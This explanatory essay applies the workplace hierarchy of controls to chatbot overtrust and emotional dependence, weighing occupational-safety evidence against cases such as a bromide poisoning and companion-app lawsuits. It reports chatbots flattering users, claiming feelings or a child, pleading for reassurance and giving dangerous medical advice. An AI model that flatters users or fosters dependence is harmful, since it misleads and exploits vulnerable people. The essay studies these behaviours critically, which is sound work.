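# Ranking safeguards against overtrust in chatbots and emotional attachment to them by the hierarchy of controls

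## Overtrust, attachment and the hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists use the hierarchy of controls to rank protective measures, from removing a hazard altogether at the top to equipping each exposed person, for instance with earplugs, at the bottom. The ranking was developed around physical dangers such as noise, chemicals and machinery. Chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language, pose different dangers. People may believe a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants, and some come to depend on one emotionally. Developers and legislators have responded with retrained models, warnings, break reminders and age limits. The hierarchy can be used to sort these measures by how much the person at risk has to do.

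A medical case from 2025 illustrates the first danger. A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) traces his psychosis to bromide, which was at more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. The man had read about the harms of table salt and decided to cut chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay. The clinicians never saw his chat log, so they don't know exactly what answer he received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning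 and no question about why the user wanted to know.

The best-known case of the second danger, emotional attachment, is the lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. It concerns Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented personas. According to the summary of the complaint in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), Sewell Setzer III's mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to one persona, withdrew from his offline activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. This case is extreme, but users of other chatbots have reported less extreme distress. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep.

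### Defining the two hazards

Overtrust is believing a chatbot to be more reliable than it is. It leads to overreliance, which is acting on the chatbot's output without checking it as much as its error rate warrants. A person can overtrust a chatbot for years without being harmed if nothing important depends on its answers. The man with bromide poisoning was harmed because he acted on what he had read and ate bromide.

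Research on AI-assisted decisions often defines overreliance by outcome. As Nguyen and colleagues describe that work, users are overreliant if they follow an output that was mistaken or harmful. This definition is convenient in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answers, but elsewhere it can make the classification depend on luck. Someone who follows ten medical answers without checking them, and finds them all right, has been no more careful than someone whose first unchecked answer was wrong. A safeguard should change the behaviour of both.

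Emotional attachment is a bond that a user feels with a chatbot. It becomes emotional dependence when the chatbot's absence distresses the user, or when the attachment displaces other relationships and activities. Only dependence is harmful by definition. Attachment may be harmless and pleasant, and some users say companion chatbots have eased their loneliness or suicidal thoughts.

The best support for keeping the two apart comes from Nguyen and colleagues' study of 114 conversations that 110 adults donated from Character.AI and Replika, another companion service, excluding pure role-play. Coders marked each user message for 14 behaviours that might signal what the researchers call emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive or that erodes a person's autonomy. The behaviours ranged from treating the chatbot as a companion with its own experiences to saying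 that nobody else could meet the user's needs. Separately, the coders looked for harm they could link to the relationship with the chatbot. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and harm appeared in about 12 (10.5% of the 114). So at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of a strong bond showed no harm.

The true figure could be higher than 10.5%, because a transcript reveals a lost friendship or a sleepless night only if the user mentions it. But the coders counted dependency itself as a harm and found it in six conversations, so part of the 10.5% is dependence rather than further harm resulting from it. The donors were also volunteers who used companion chatbots, so they may not be typical of chatbot users. Five conversations contained about 61% of all the marked messages, and this concentration seems the finding least likely to be an accident of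 method. A safeguard that prevented every attachment would take something away from many people to protect a few.

People who call themselves dependent on chatbots may mean practical reliance rather than an emotional bond. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Most of these 74 meant practical reliance. On a five-point scale, their median answer was 5 for using chatbots to make life easier. For using chatbots to manage their feelings, it was 2, against 1 for everyone else. Participants described dependence in their own words as constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and losing abilities as a result. Existing questionnaires on AI dependence did not score the 74 as dependent. Their problem is closer to overreliance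 than to emotional dependence, so a safeguard against loneliness or romantic attachment would not address it.

### From source to person

In safety work, a hazard is a source of possible harm, and it injures people only when they are exposed to it. Noise, for example, comes from a machine, fills a room for some hours of each shift and reaches workers who may or may not be wearing earplugs. Overtrust in chatbots and emotional attachment to them follow a similar route from source through exposure to person, and a safeguard can interrupt it at any of these three points.

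In overtrust, the source of harm is an answer that is wrong, or right only in some other context, but written as fluently as a correct one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, adds to the problem because it makes a user's mistaken guess seem independently confirmed. Exposure depends on how often the person asks and on what is at stake, so a wrong answer about a film does less damage than one about a symptom. At the last step, the person checks the answer or acts on it. Bromide does have uses other than in food, and the clinicians thought the man had probably read about one such as cleaning. If so, the answer lacked a warning, and the man made the mistake of applying a fact about chemistry to his diet.

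A lawsuit from July 2026 involves a longer exposure. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that he consulted ChatGPT-4o for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. According to the complaint, as Quartz (2026) reported it, ChatGPT's advice was to stay home, rest in a recliner, and consider the problem serious enough for a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes. Weeks later he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, that nearly killed him. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters locates the failure at the source, in the product itself, while OpenAI's reply leaves it to users to know what the product is not for.

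The source of emotional dependence is relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning output that invites a personal bond, such as a claim to have feelings or a plea for the user to stay. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, lists sycophancy among the risky features too, along with human-like design, devices that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. The commission acknowledges that there is little population-level evidence that these features cause emotional harm. The existing evidence is mostly correlations and individual cases. The commission also declines to separate "companion" chatbots from general ones, arguing that the risks come from the underlying technology and design, however the product is labelled.

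A single wrong answer about a drug can put a person in hospital, whereas dependence builds up through exposure over many exchanges. Nguyen and colleagues point out that one supportive reply may be appropriate while hundreds of them, each encouraging a user's retreat from other people, are not. Tests that grade a model one reply at a time can miss this. The user also plays a part, by either taking the chatbot's comfort and still meeting friends or using it to replace them. The transcripts from Nguyen and colleagues include a user who told the chatbot, "Sometimes I feel like you don't care if I come around anymore." The researchers classed the remark as a sign of distress because the user took the chatbot's seeming indifference as a threat to a bond that mattered.

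### How many people are affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and about 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder calculated that this share amounted to 1.2 million people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially as its methods improved.

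Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when a detector seldom errs. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are heavily attached, and that a detector finds all 150 but also wrongly flags one in 500 of the others. It will flag about 200 people by mistake, more than it flags correctly. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said that it accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. The company also wrote its own definition, which targets attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The 0.15% is therefore closer to a rough count of possible dependence than of attachment in general, despite the wording.

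Ordinary companion use is far more common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness drives young people to chatbots, whether chatbots affect their social lives, or whether something else explains both. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, which does not suggest that young people have replaced friends with chatbots. Not all users valued their AI companions highly. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, but only 12% of the Poles did.

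Among American adults of all ages, about half use chatbots and 14% have turned to them for companionship or emotional support, according to the 2026 Pew survey that JCOTS cites. These percentages are compatible with OpenAI's 0.15% because the surveys asked people whether they had ever used a chatbot in a certain way, while OpenAI searched one week's conversations for signs of trouble.

Overtrust is harder to measure, because an observer would need to know which answers were wrong and whether the user had checked them. Courts are one of the few places where an opposing party has a reason to check. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that the database held 1,398 cases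 in early May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October. The rise may reflect more use of AI or more vigilant judges, and an error rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many filings were written with AI. Many of the cases concern people without a lawyer, but many concern lawyers, so legal training does not always prevent overtrust. In one case from May 2026, Georgia's supreme court suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and vacated the trial court's order.

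### The five levels

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sets out the standard five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*. A noisy factory machine can illustrate all five. Most of the measures below come from NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to Hearing Loss Control* (2024).

Elimination removes the hazard. The factory changes its process so that it no longer needs the machine that puts people's hearing at risk.

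Substitution replaces the hazard with something less hazardous that serves the same purpose, in this case a quieter machine. NIOSH says the buyer has to compare the new risks with the old ones, since a quieter machine might leak solvent. Elimination and substitution are cheapest at the design stage and can be very difficult to introduce into an existing process.

An engineering control leaves the machine in place and reduces how much of the hazard reaches people, without their having to act. The factory can enclose the machine in an insulated room, put a barrier in front of it, or give the operator a soundproof booth. According to NIOSH, the best engineering controls are part of the original equipment, are hard for users to tamper with and do not get in the way of the work. The last point matters because a guard that slows the job down gives people a reason to take it off.

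Administrative controls change what people do. The factory schedules loud work for hours when few people are present, rotates workers through quieter tasks, trains them, and provides quiet places for breaks. These measures don't reduce the noise itself, and rotation can expose more workers to it, which NIOSH warns against.

Personal protective equipment (PPE) is protection that each person must put on and use correctly every time. For noise, this means earplugs or earmuffs, which NIOSH recommends when the other measures cannot reduce the noise to a safe level and it exceeds 85 decibels. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's workplace noise policy, *Noise Exposure Reduction*, treats them as the last resort because people overlook earplugs, wear them badly or damage them.

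NIOSH uses this order because the upper three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", as it put it in *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016). An insulated room protects a worker who is tired, new to the job or distracted. A rota protects the worker only if a supervisor keeps to it, and an earplug only if the worker wears it. NIOSH says the lower levels can also be effective, and in its guidance on noise it expects employers to combine several measures. The ranking describes what tends to work best in general, and how well workplace studies support it is a separate question.

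The same reasoning applies fairly easily to chatbots. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes protects people who read it, believe it and then check the answer. People have to do even more to benefit from a course on checking AI output. If a developer trains a model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong, or to stop claiming that it misses the user, this changes what users see whether or not they decide to use a safeguard.

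The comparison with noise is loose, though. Emotional support has no numerical limit like the ones used to protect hearing. Nguyen and colleagues gave up on setting a threshold by intensity because they would have had to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much, so they looked for compulsive or exclusive patterns instead. Factory workers also don't want the noise, whereas many users want a companion's warmth and nearly all want quick answers. The feature a safety engineer would remove first may therefore be the one users came for. Users can also switch to another product, while a worker usually can't move away from a loud machine.

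Only evidence on chatbots themselves can show whether the ranking holds despite these differences, meaning whether a safeguard's level predicts how well it works. Testing this requires first assigning each safeguard to a level, and several assignments are open to dispute because the same measure can look like a change to the product or like another notice to the user.

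## Why protective equipment, rules and training underperform at work

Workplace research supports the hierarchy of controls, with better evidence for the top and bottom of the ranking than for the middle. Some of the most useful studies address the narrower question of whether a safeguard still works when the worker does nothing.

Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues' Campbell review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (2022), compared a wider range of safety measures than any earlier review they could find. They searched for studies up to July 2015 and analysed 100, covering 120 interventions against sudden injuries such as cuts, falls and needle pricks. In 16 studies, researchers assigned the safety measure at random. Another 30 compared groups before and after a change without random assignment, and 54 tracked injuries over time, often because a law or a new device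 had reached everyone at once. The reviewers rated 50 of the 120 evaluations as low in quality.

Most results are odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1 means that a measure made no difference, and 0.5 means that it halved the odds of injury. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval. If it includes 1, the results are consistent with the measure having no effect.

| Measure | Controlled studies without random assignment | Randomised trials |
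|---|---|---|
| Engineering controls | 0.28 (0.10–0.75) | 0.72 (0.29–1.83) |
| Combined measures for individuals and organisations | 0.62 (0.40–0.96) | 0.88 (0.67–1.17) |
| Group discussions | – | 0.67 (0.38–1.21) |
| Teaching | 0.90 (0.56–1.46) | – |
| Inspection and enforcement | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.99 (0.89–1.10) |
| Physical training | 1.04 (0.75–1.44) | – |

These figures cover up to a year of follow-up, except those for enforcement, which cover one to three years. Dyreborg and colleagues report strong evidence that engineering controls, in which they include elimination and substitution, prevent more injuries than other approaches. Measures aimed at individual workers had little or no effect overall.

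The engineering figure of 0.28 needs careful reading because it pools only two studies. In one, hospitals adopted safer bins for used needles and other sharp objects. In the other, young workers received a safer knife for opening boxes. Injuries involving the bins fell steeply (odds ratio 0.18), but sharps injuries of all kinds fell only modestly (0.85). The pooled figure uses the 0.18. With 0.85 instead, it would be about 0.84, close to the figure for teaching. Neither choice is wrong, but a safer bin can prevent only injuries that happen at the bin, whereas a lecture on needles is supposed to prevent all needle injuries, so the lecture is judged by a harder test. The reviewers note that the weaker behavioural programmes often aimed at every kind of injury rather than at a specific hazard.

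Comparisons within one trade are fairer. Logging companies in West Virginia that replaced some chainsaw work with mechanical felling had an odds ratio of 0.27 (0.14–0.52) compared with the rest of the industry. A programme for loggers in the same state that gave company representatives eight hours of training, with site visits and incentives, had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.44–2.27). The study of box knives found 0.91 for training and 0.51 for the safer knife, though neither result was distinguishable from no effect. One randomised trial on hospital wards pointed the other way, with an odds ratio of 0.72 for safer needles and 0.45 for a one-hour discussion of needle injuries, but both intervals were too wide to rank the two.

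Dyreborg and colleagues found only two studies of administrative controls, which sit in the middle of the hierarchy. That was too few to estimate an effect. In one, liquor stores that handled cash more safely and improved their lighting and signs had fewer robberies. In the other, nurses who adopted standard precautions against infected blood showed no significant improvement.

The reviewers also did not treat personal protective equipment as a separate category. They counted surgeons' double gloves and a new uniform for New York firefighters as engineering controls, although people wear both. The gloves reduced the odds of a perforation to 0.33, and the uniform reduced the odds of leg burns to 0.36. So part of the evidence for engineering controls comes from protective equipment that worked where wearing it was a standard part of the job.

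### The decision to use a safeguard

Engineering controls worked best when they took effect without a worker or workplace having to choose to use them. The clearest examples are hospital needles with built-in guards. Two hospitals that switched to safer needles, trained their staff and then removed the old needles cut their needle injury rates to 20% and 49% of earlier levels. An 800-bed hospital in Texas introduced safer syringes and needle-free drips but left the older devices within reach, and its rate fell only to 78% of its earlier level.

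These hospitals also differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing the old stock. But lifting equipment for patients shows a similar pattern. After three care homes installed ceiling lifts, the injury rate among staff fell to 0.56 times its earlier level. At a large medical centre that provided mobile lifts and a policy of minimal lifting by hand, the rate was essentially unchanged, at 1.01 times its earlier level. Few staff there adopted the lifts, which they had to fetch and operate for each patient.

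Some safeguards require effort from workers but leave them no alternative. In another hospital study, staff had to push a sheath over the needle after taking blood, but the hospital had withdrawn the old needles. Injuries still fell, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (0.51–0.75). Removing the alternative may therefore matter as much as automating the safeguard. A chatbot developer that released a more cautious model but kept the old one in the menu would repeat what the Texas hospital did.

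The pooled figures support the principle less firmly than the review's summary suggests. In controlled studies, safeguards that work automatically had an odds ratio of 0.31 (0.24–0.42), but the reviewers give no matching figure for those that need action. In studies that tracked injuries over time, the figures were 0.58 (0.46–0.71) for automatic safeguards and 0.55 (0.30–1.01) for the others. These two estimates are almost the same, and the second is only less precise, but Dyreborg and colleagues read them as a sign that automatic safeguards work better. The hospital cases remain the best support for the principle, because they show how the choice weakened the safeguard.

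### Evidence on hearing protection

Harm from overtrust resembles an accident because a single unchecked answer can cause it. Emotional dependence develops over many exchanges, so it is closer to hearing loss, which the Campbell reviewers left out because it comes from long exposure. Two reviews by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, examine how well measures against workplace noise protect people.

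Noise is a textbook example of the hierarchy, but the preference for quieter machines rests more on physics than on trials. *Interventions to prevent hearing loss caused by noise at work*, a 2017 Cochrane review, found 29 studies, but no controlled study had tested engineering controls in real workplaces. It also found 107 uncontrolled cases in which companies bought quieter equipment, moved noisy machines away or put panels around them. Average noise reductions ranged from 11 to 20 decibels, but nobody measured how much noise the workers received or followed them over the long term. TheSTUDY closest to a field test was in underground coal mining, where miners' exposure fell by roughly 4.5 decibels after stricter legislation took effect.

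Hearing protectors cut noise by about 20 decibels on average. In two randomised trials with 140 workers, instruction in how to insert earplugs added 8.6 decibels of protection compared with no instruction. Every 3-decibel reduction halves the sound energy, so workers who were taught received about a seventh as much as those who were not. On-site training aimed at the noise itself made no difference to workers' exposure after four months, compared with written or other information alone.

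The effect of protectors on hearing is much less certain. In four long-term studies, workers who made better use of protectors had lower odds of hearing loss (odds ratio 0.40, confidence interval 0.23 to 0.69), but Cochrane rated this evidence as very low quality. Other studies followed workers in hearing loss prevention programmes, which combine protectors with measures such as training and hearing tests. At 4 kilohertz, these workers had lost 1.8 decibels more hearing than people who did not work in noise (confidence interval −0.6 to 4.2). The programmes may therefore have protected hearing completely, or left workers with the 4.2 decibel loss that five years of exposure to 85 decibels would cause.

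The second review, Cochrane's *Do earplug fit tests plus training on how to fit earplugs help* (2024), covers three trials with 756 participants. A fit test measures how much noise an earplug keeps out of a particular person's ear. Adding simple instructions to the test improved protection by 1.6 decibels after one month, 0.4 after four months and 0.15 in the long term, but none of these gains was distinguishable from zero. Extensive instructions added more than 8 decibels, but researchers measured this only immediately after the lesson, so it is unknown whether the skill lasted. None of the trials measured whether fit testing led people to wear their earplugs more consistently.

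### The cost of part-time wearing

Even a perfectly fitted earplug does nothing while it is in a pocket. Decibels are logarithmic, so a protector that cuts noise by 30 decibels lets through one thousandth of the sound energy. Suppose that a protector cuts noise by A decibels and that a worker wears it for a fraction p of the time. For the rest of the time, 1 − p, all the energy reaches the ear. Adding the two parts and converting the sum back into decibels gives the effective protection:

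−10 log₁₀[(1 − p) + p × 10^(−A/10)]

For a 30-decibel protector worn 90% of the time, the sum in the brackets is 0.1 + 0.0009, or 0.1009, which corresponds to about 10 decibels of protection. If the worker wears it half the time, the sum is 0.5005 and the protection is 3 decibels. The formula assumes that the noise is steady and that harm depends on total sound energy.

| Share of time worn | 30-decibel protector | 20-decibel protector | 10-decibel protector |
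|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 19.6 | 17.0 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

A hearing protector worn 90% of the time can't provide more than 10 decibels of protection, however good it is. A 30-decibel earmuff that comes off for 48 minutes of an eight-hour shift therefore protects the worker no better than an enclosure that cuts the machine's noise by 10 decibels all day.

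*Removal of hearing protectors severely reduces protection*, by the British workplace regulator HSE, gives a similar example of a 25-decibel protector that a worker needs for one noisy hour a day. By the formula, taking it off for two minutes of that hour lowers the protection to about 14 decibels. The equipment maker uvex cites a table by an Australian regulator, WorkSafe Victoria, in which a 30-decibel protector worn 98.6% of the time provides 18 decibels, and the formula gives the same result.

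Workers also lose most of the benefit of a better-fitting earplug if they wear it only part of the time. If instruction raises an earplug's protection from 21.4 to 30 decibels, a worker who never takes it out gains the full 8.6 decibels, while one who wears it 90% of the time gains about 0.2.

The logarithmic scale makes the loss look larger than it is. Wearing the protector 90% of the time still removes about 90% of the sound energy. But the remaining energy is about 100 times what it would be with constant wear, and nearly all of it arrives while the protector is off, when a better protector would not help.

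### Five causes of failure

The most basic reason protective equipment underperforms is that workers often do not wear it. Hearing protectors can be uncomfortable, and they make it harder to hear speech and warning signals. 3M, which makes hearing protectors, cites a 2021 NIOSH announcement that over half of noise-exposed workers do not use them in noise. There is little evidence that persuading workers to wear them is effective. *A systematic review of the interventions to promote the wearing of hearing protection* (El Dib, Atallah and colleagues, 2007) found only two randomised studies, and a 30-minute computer programme tailored to each worker's risks did no better than a video.

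Misuse is a separate problem, because a worker may wear an earplug all day without knowing it leaks. Cochrane puts the share of users with poorly fitting protectors at perhaps 40%, but the figure varies with the workers and the standard. *Personal earplug fit testing identifies below-target attenuation* reports that nearly two-thirds of military aviation personnel got less noise reduction from their earplugs than the target. Chiu and Wan (2020), in *Individual Fit Testing of Hearing-Protection Devices Based on Microphones in Real Ears*, found ineffective protection in 23 of 105 measurements on Taiwanese workers, some taken after retraining. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Earplugs in Preventing Noise-Induced Hearing Loss* reports that earplugs at a Chinese car-parts factory cut noise by 7 decibels on average, in theory enough for only 54% of the 315 workers exposed to 85 decibels or more.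 HSE advises employers to subtract 4 decibels from manufacturers' ratings to allow for real conditions, a much smaller correction than this factory would have needed.

Protective equipment and safety programmes can also become less effective over time. Earmuff seals get damaged, headbands lose their tension and foam plugs harden, so HSE's *Hearing protection* tells employers to keep checking them. One hospital programme in the Campbell review combined lifting equipment with training, and back injuries declined while the hospital was introducing it but declined less afterwards. Its evaluators blamed waning interest, reduced funds and a lack of storage space for the lifts. Engineering controls can weaken too. In studies that tracked injuries for more than three years, Dyreborg and colleagues found limited evidence that these controls had only a small effect.

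Fourth, personal equipment protects only the wearer. A quieter machine helps everyone in the room, including visitors and untrained new employees, whereas each extra person needs earplugs and a lesson in using them. The same difference appeared in a trial of catheters, the tubes that staff insert into a vein. Catheters with an automatic guard were better at keeping splashes of blood off the surroundings than those with a guard that staff had to trigger.

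Finally, equipment, rules and training shift responsibility to the person exposed. If an earplug fails, the employer can point to the instructions, much as OpenAI answered Scott Winters's lawsuit by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor. Shifting the cost of injuries can also discourage people from reporting them, which hides failures. One hospital in the Campbell review made each clinical unit pay for its staff's injuries when it introduced patient lifts. Reported injuries fell immediately, but few staff were using the lifts, and the reviewers thought underreporting was the more likely explanation. When a Finnish insurer rewarded farmers for making few claims, claims for minor injuries fell, but claims for injuries causing 30 or more days of disability did not.

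### Evidence against a strict ranking

Protective equipment can work very well if an employer enforces its use. A Norwegian metalworking company made eye protection compulsory and dismissed workers after two warnings. Eye injuries fell from 6.09 to 0.42 per million working hours and stayed low for ten years. This was a simple before-and-after comparison at one site, but a 93% fall that lasts a decade is unlikely to be due to chance. The company largely took the decision to wear eye protection away from workers by threatening to dismiss them, a threat that few organisations outside a workplace can make.

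Some training works too. A Swedish telephone company tried four ways of reducing road accidents among its drivers. The odds ratios for accidents were 0.53 for group discussions, 0.60 for about eight hours of driving instruction, and 0.72 for a bonus that shrank with each accident, though the bonus may also have discouraged drivers from reporting accidents. A safety campaign had no significant effect (1.39). The driving instruction had drivers practise a specific skill, while the group discussions had them work out their own solutions, and the company had agreed to follow up their suggestions.

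Dyreborg and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that workers do not need training. They consider it essential but do not expect it to reduce injuries on its own. The hospitals with the largest drops in needle injuries trained their staff before removing the old needles.

A more general objection is that much of the research is of limited quality. Researchers at RAND Europe assessed 53 reviews published since 2015 for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025). They found support for some measures in specific settings, but too little good evidence for general conclusions about what works across occupations. Most of the studies reviewed were poor to moderate in quality, and small or non-random samples had probably inflated some effects. The Campbell figures are consistent with such inflation, since the randomised trials show the weaker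 effect in all three rows of the first table that have both kinds of estimate.

In one of the reviews, only three of 90 evaluations of safety training measured accidents or injuries. The rest relied on outcomes such as knowledge, attitudes or behaviour, which may or may not lead to fewer injuries. Training's poor record therefore partly reflects a lack of evidence, which Lloyd's Register Foundation cautions is not the same as evidence that training fails. The foundation lists the reviews behind the hierarchy, the Campbell review and both Cochrane reviews, among 18 that met a high methodological standard. Its main criticism is of the studies available to them.

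Controls higher in the hierarchy are also insufficient for some hazards. According to *CDC Grand Rounds*, engineering and administrative controls may not be enough for firearms or aircraft noise above 140 decibels, and people exposed to it need protectors that reduce the noise by 30 to 40 decibels. With that much protection, even a few minutes without the equipment undo most of its effect.

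## How to decide which level a chatbot safeguard belongs to

The hazard in a noisy factory is obvious, but researchers and campaigners have pointed to at least three different hazards with chatbots: the chatbot's human-like behaviour, its inaccurate or flattering answers, and the unmet need that brings people to it. The same safeguard can rank near the top of the hierarchy or near the bottom, depending on which of these is treated as the hazard.

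In *From bans to recalls*, Bernstein (2026) blames the way companies design companion chatbots. Companies give the chatbots a human voice, a lasting memory, an invented past, and simulated needs and desires, and make them flatter users. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described how such needs made them feel responsible for their companions' emotional well-being. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. Of the five most common signs of emotional overreliance in the donated chats studied by Nguyen and colleagues, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion coincided with harm most often, 27 times. A raw count favours common behaviours, so this is only weak evidence that seeing the chatbot as a companion causes the harm.

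*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) examined 52 incidents from a public database of AI incidents in which a chatbot's output had caused harm or could have. It found two underlying factors. The first was inappropriate output, as when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds and the airline had to pay. The second was that the chatbot presented itself as a person or partner. Some incidents involved both, as when Meta's chatbot confidently described a child of its own in a parents' support group.

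The case for treating unmet need as the hazard comes from interviews. For Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, researchers interviewed chatbot users, therapists and designers, who repeatedly said that people turn to general-purpose chatbots when they are alone, often when they are emotionally vulnerable. The participants knew they were not talking to a human and found comfort anyway. A reader could conclude that loneliness is the real hazard and that chatbots are only one of the things lonely people turn to.

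| Measure | If the hazard is human-like behaviour | If it is wrong or flattering answers | If it is unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a companion chatbot | Elimination | Little effect, since other chatbots also err | No effect on the need, and one comfort fewer |
| Training a model to stop claiming feelings | Substitution | Little effect | Engineering control |
| Training a model to flatter less | Little effect | Substitution | Engineering control |
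| A befriending scheme for lonely people | Administrative control | Little effect | Elimination, if it works |

The two kinds of training drop a level in the last column because they leave the loneliness in place and only obstruct one route from it to dependence. The befriending scheme moves the furthest because it removes the source of the problem if the concern is loneliness, but changes how people spend their evenings if the concern is human-like behaviour.

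The international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, for people who draft safety standards for all kinds of products, including household ones. Its definitions of hazards and vulnerable consumers help in choosing a safeguard's level. The guide defines a vulnerable consumer as someone at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. Loneliness is more a vulnerability of this kind than a hazard. It puts a person at greater risk from a chatbot that begs its user to stay, but a designer can remove the begging and not the loneliness.

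For overtrust, the hazard is the chatbot's wrong or flattering answers, and for emotional dependence, it is the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour. A drawback of defining the hazards this way is that a developer can remove them from its own product while the user remains just as lonely and can still switch to a competitor's app.

Relationship-seeking behaviour also has several parts, so a developer cannot remove it with a single change. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. They attribute the sense of a mutual relationship to three features: replies that respond to what the user has just said, continuity between conversations, and the impression that somebody is there. Training a model to stop claiming feelings affects only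 the last of these. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) distinguishes human-like behaviour that companies seem to have designed, such as empathetic replies, from behaviour that may have emerged by accident from training on human writing, such as vivid descriptions of sensations. Companies can switch off features they built, but removing unintended behaviour takes further training.

The harm may also come from a sequence of warm and appropriate replies, as *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes. A filter that judges one message at a time could pass every reply.

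### Two published orderings for AI

Most catalogues of AI safeguards do not rank them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) groups 831 measures from 13 frameworks by type, such as governance or technical security. Stanley and Lettie sorted 30 strategies by the stage of a conversation at which they apply, from processing the user's message to presenting the reply. Their scheme puts data cleaning and prompt writing in the same stage, although a company can undo a prompt change in a minute, faster than it could undo data cleaning. These catalogues help a developer see which safeguards are missing, but not decide which to adopt first.

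Two groups have proposed an order, and they disagree about changes to the model itself.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the three steps in ISO/IEC Guide 51. Designers should first make the product inherently safe by changing its design or the way it operates. If that is not enough, they should add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on information for users. ISO/IEC chose this order because protection inherent in a product is likely to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can get round them, and users may not follow instructions. Ziosi and colleagues adapt the steps into four levels for AI, in this order: the data a model learns from; the training that shapes its behaviour; the monitors, filters and other controls around the model; and the documentation and incident reports that help other organisations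 protect people.

McDermid and colleagues at the University of York put conventionally engineered controls outside the model first. They rank changes inside the model lower because it is hard to establish good grounds for confidence in them. Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of any critical component, and nobody has that for a large neural network. A timer that ends a session, by contrast, is simple enough to test thoroughly.

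A developer who followed Ziosi and colleagues would therefore retrain the model to avoid flattery before building a session timer, while one who followed the York group would build the timer first.

Guide 51's order assumes that inherent features last. A machine without a blade cannot cut anyone, but a model trained not to flatter still contains whatever produced the flattery, and may flatter again in circumstances that the training did not cover. Ziosi and colleagues share this doubt, though they keep the order. They report emerging evidence that filtering the training data can keep a model ignorant of complex subjects in science and engineering, but does not remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Flattery and emotional warmth seem closer to toxicity than to scientific knowledge, so filtering may not reduce them much. Training on human approval, which a developer would use to reduce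 sycophancy, is also one of its causes, because people tend to approve of being agreed with.

Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often test behavioural training on short conversations, but the most severe harms build up slowly. Their example is a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of separate chats in which ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on how developers argue that an AI system is safe, discusses training on human preferences under hazard elimination, but as an example that falls short because some harmful output remains.

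The York order has the opposite weakness. Ordinary code can count minutes, lock an account or display a fixed message, but it cannot detect whether an answer flatters the user. That takes a second trained model outside the chatbot, which is not much easier to assure than the chatbot itself. Ziosi and colleagues also describe techniques for steering a running model as brittle, and point out that monitoring mainly detects trouble. It reduces risk only if a person or another part of the system responds in time.

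Ziosi and colleagues rank safeguards mostly by where they act, and the York group ranks them by how much anyone can rely on them. Both approaches have merit, but a safeguard can rank high on one and low on the other, so it makes sense to assess the two properties separately.

### Four tests

These questions can be put to any chatbot safeguard:

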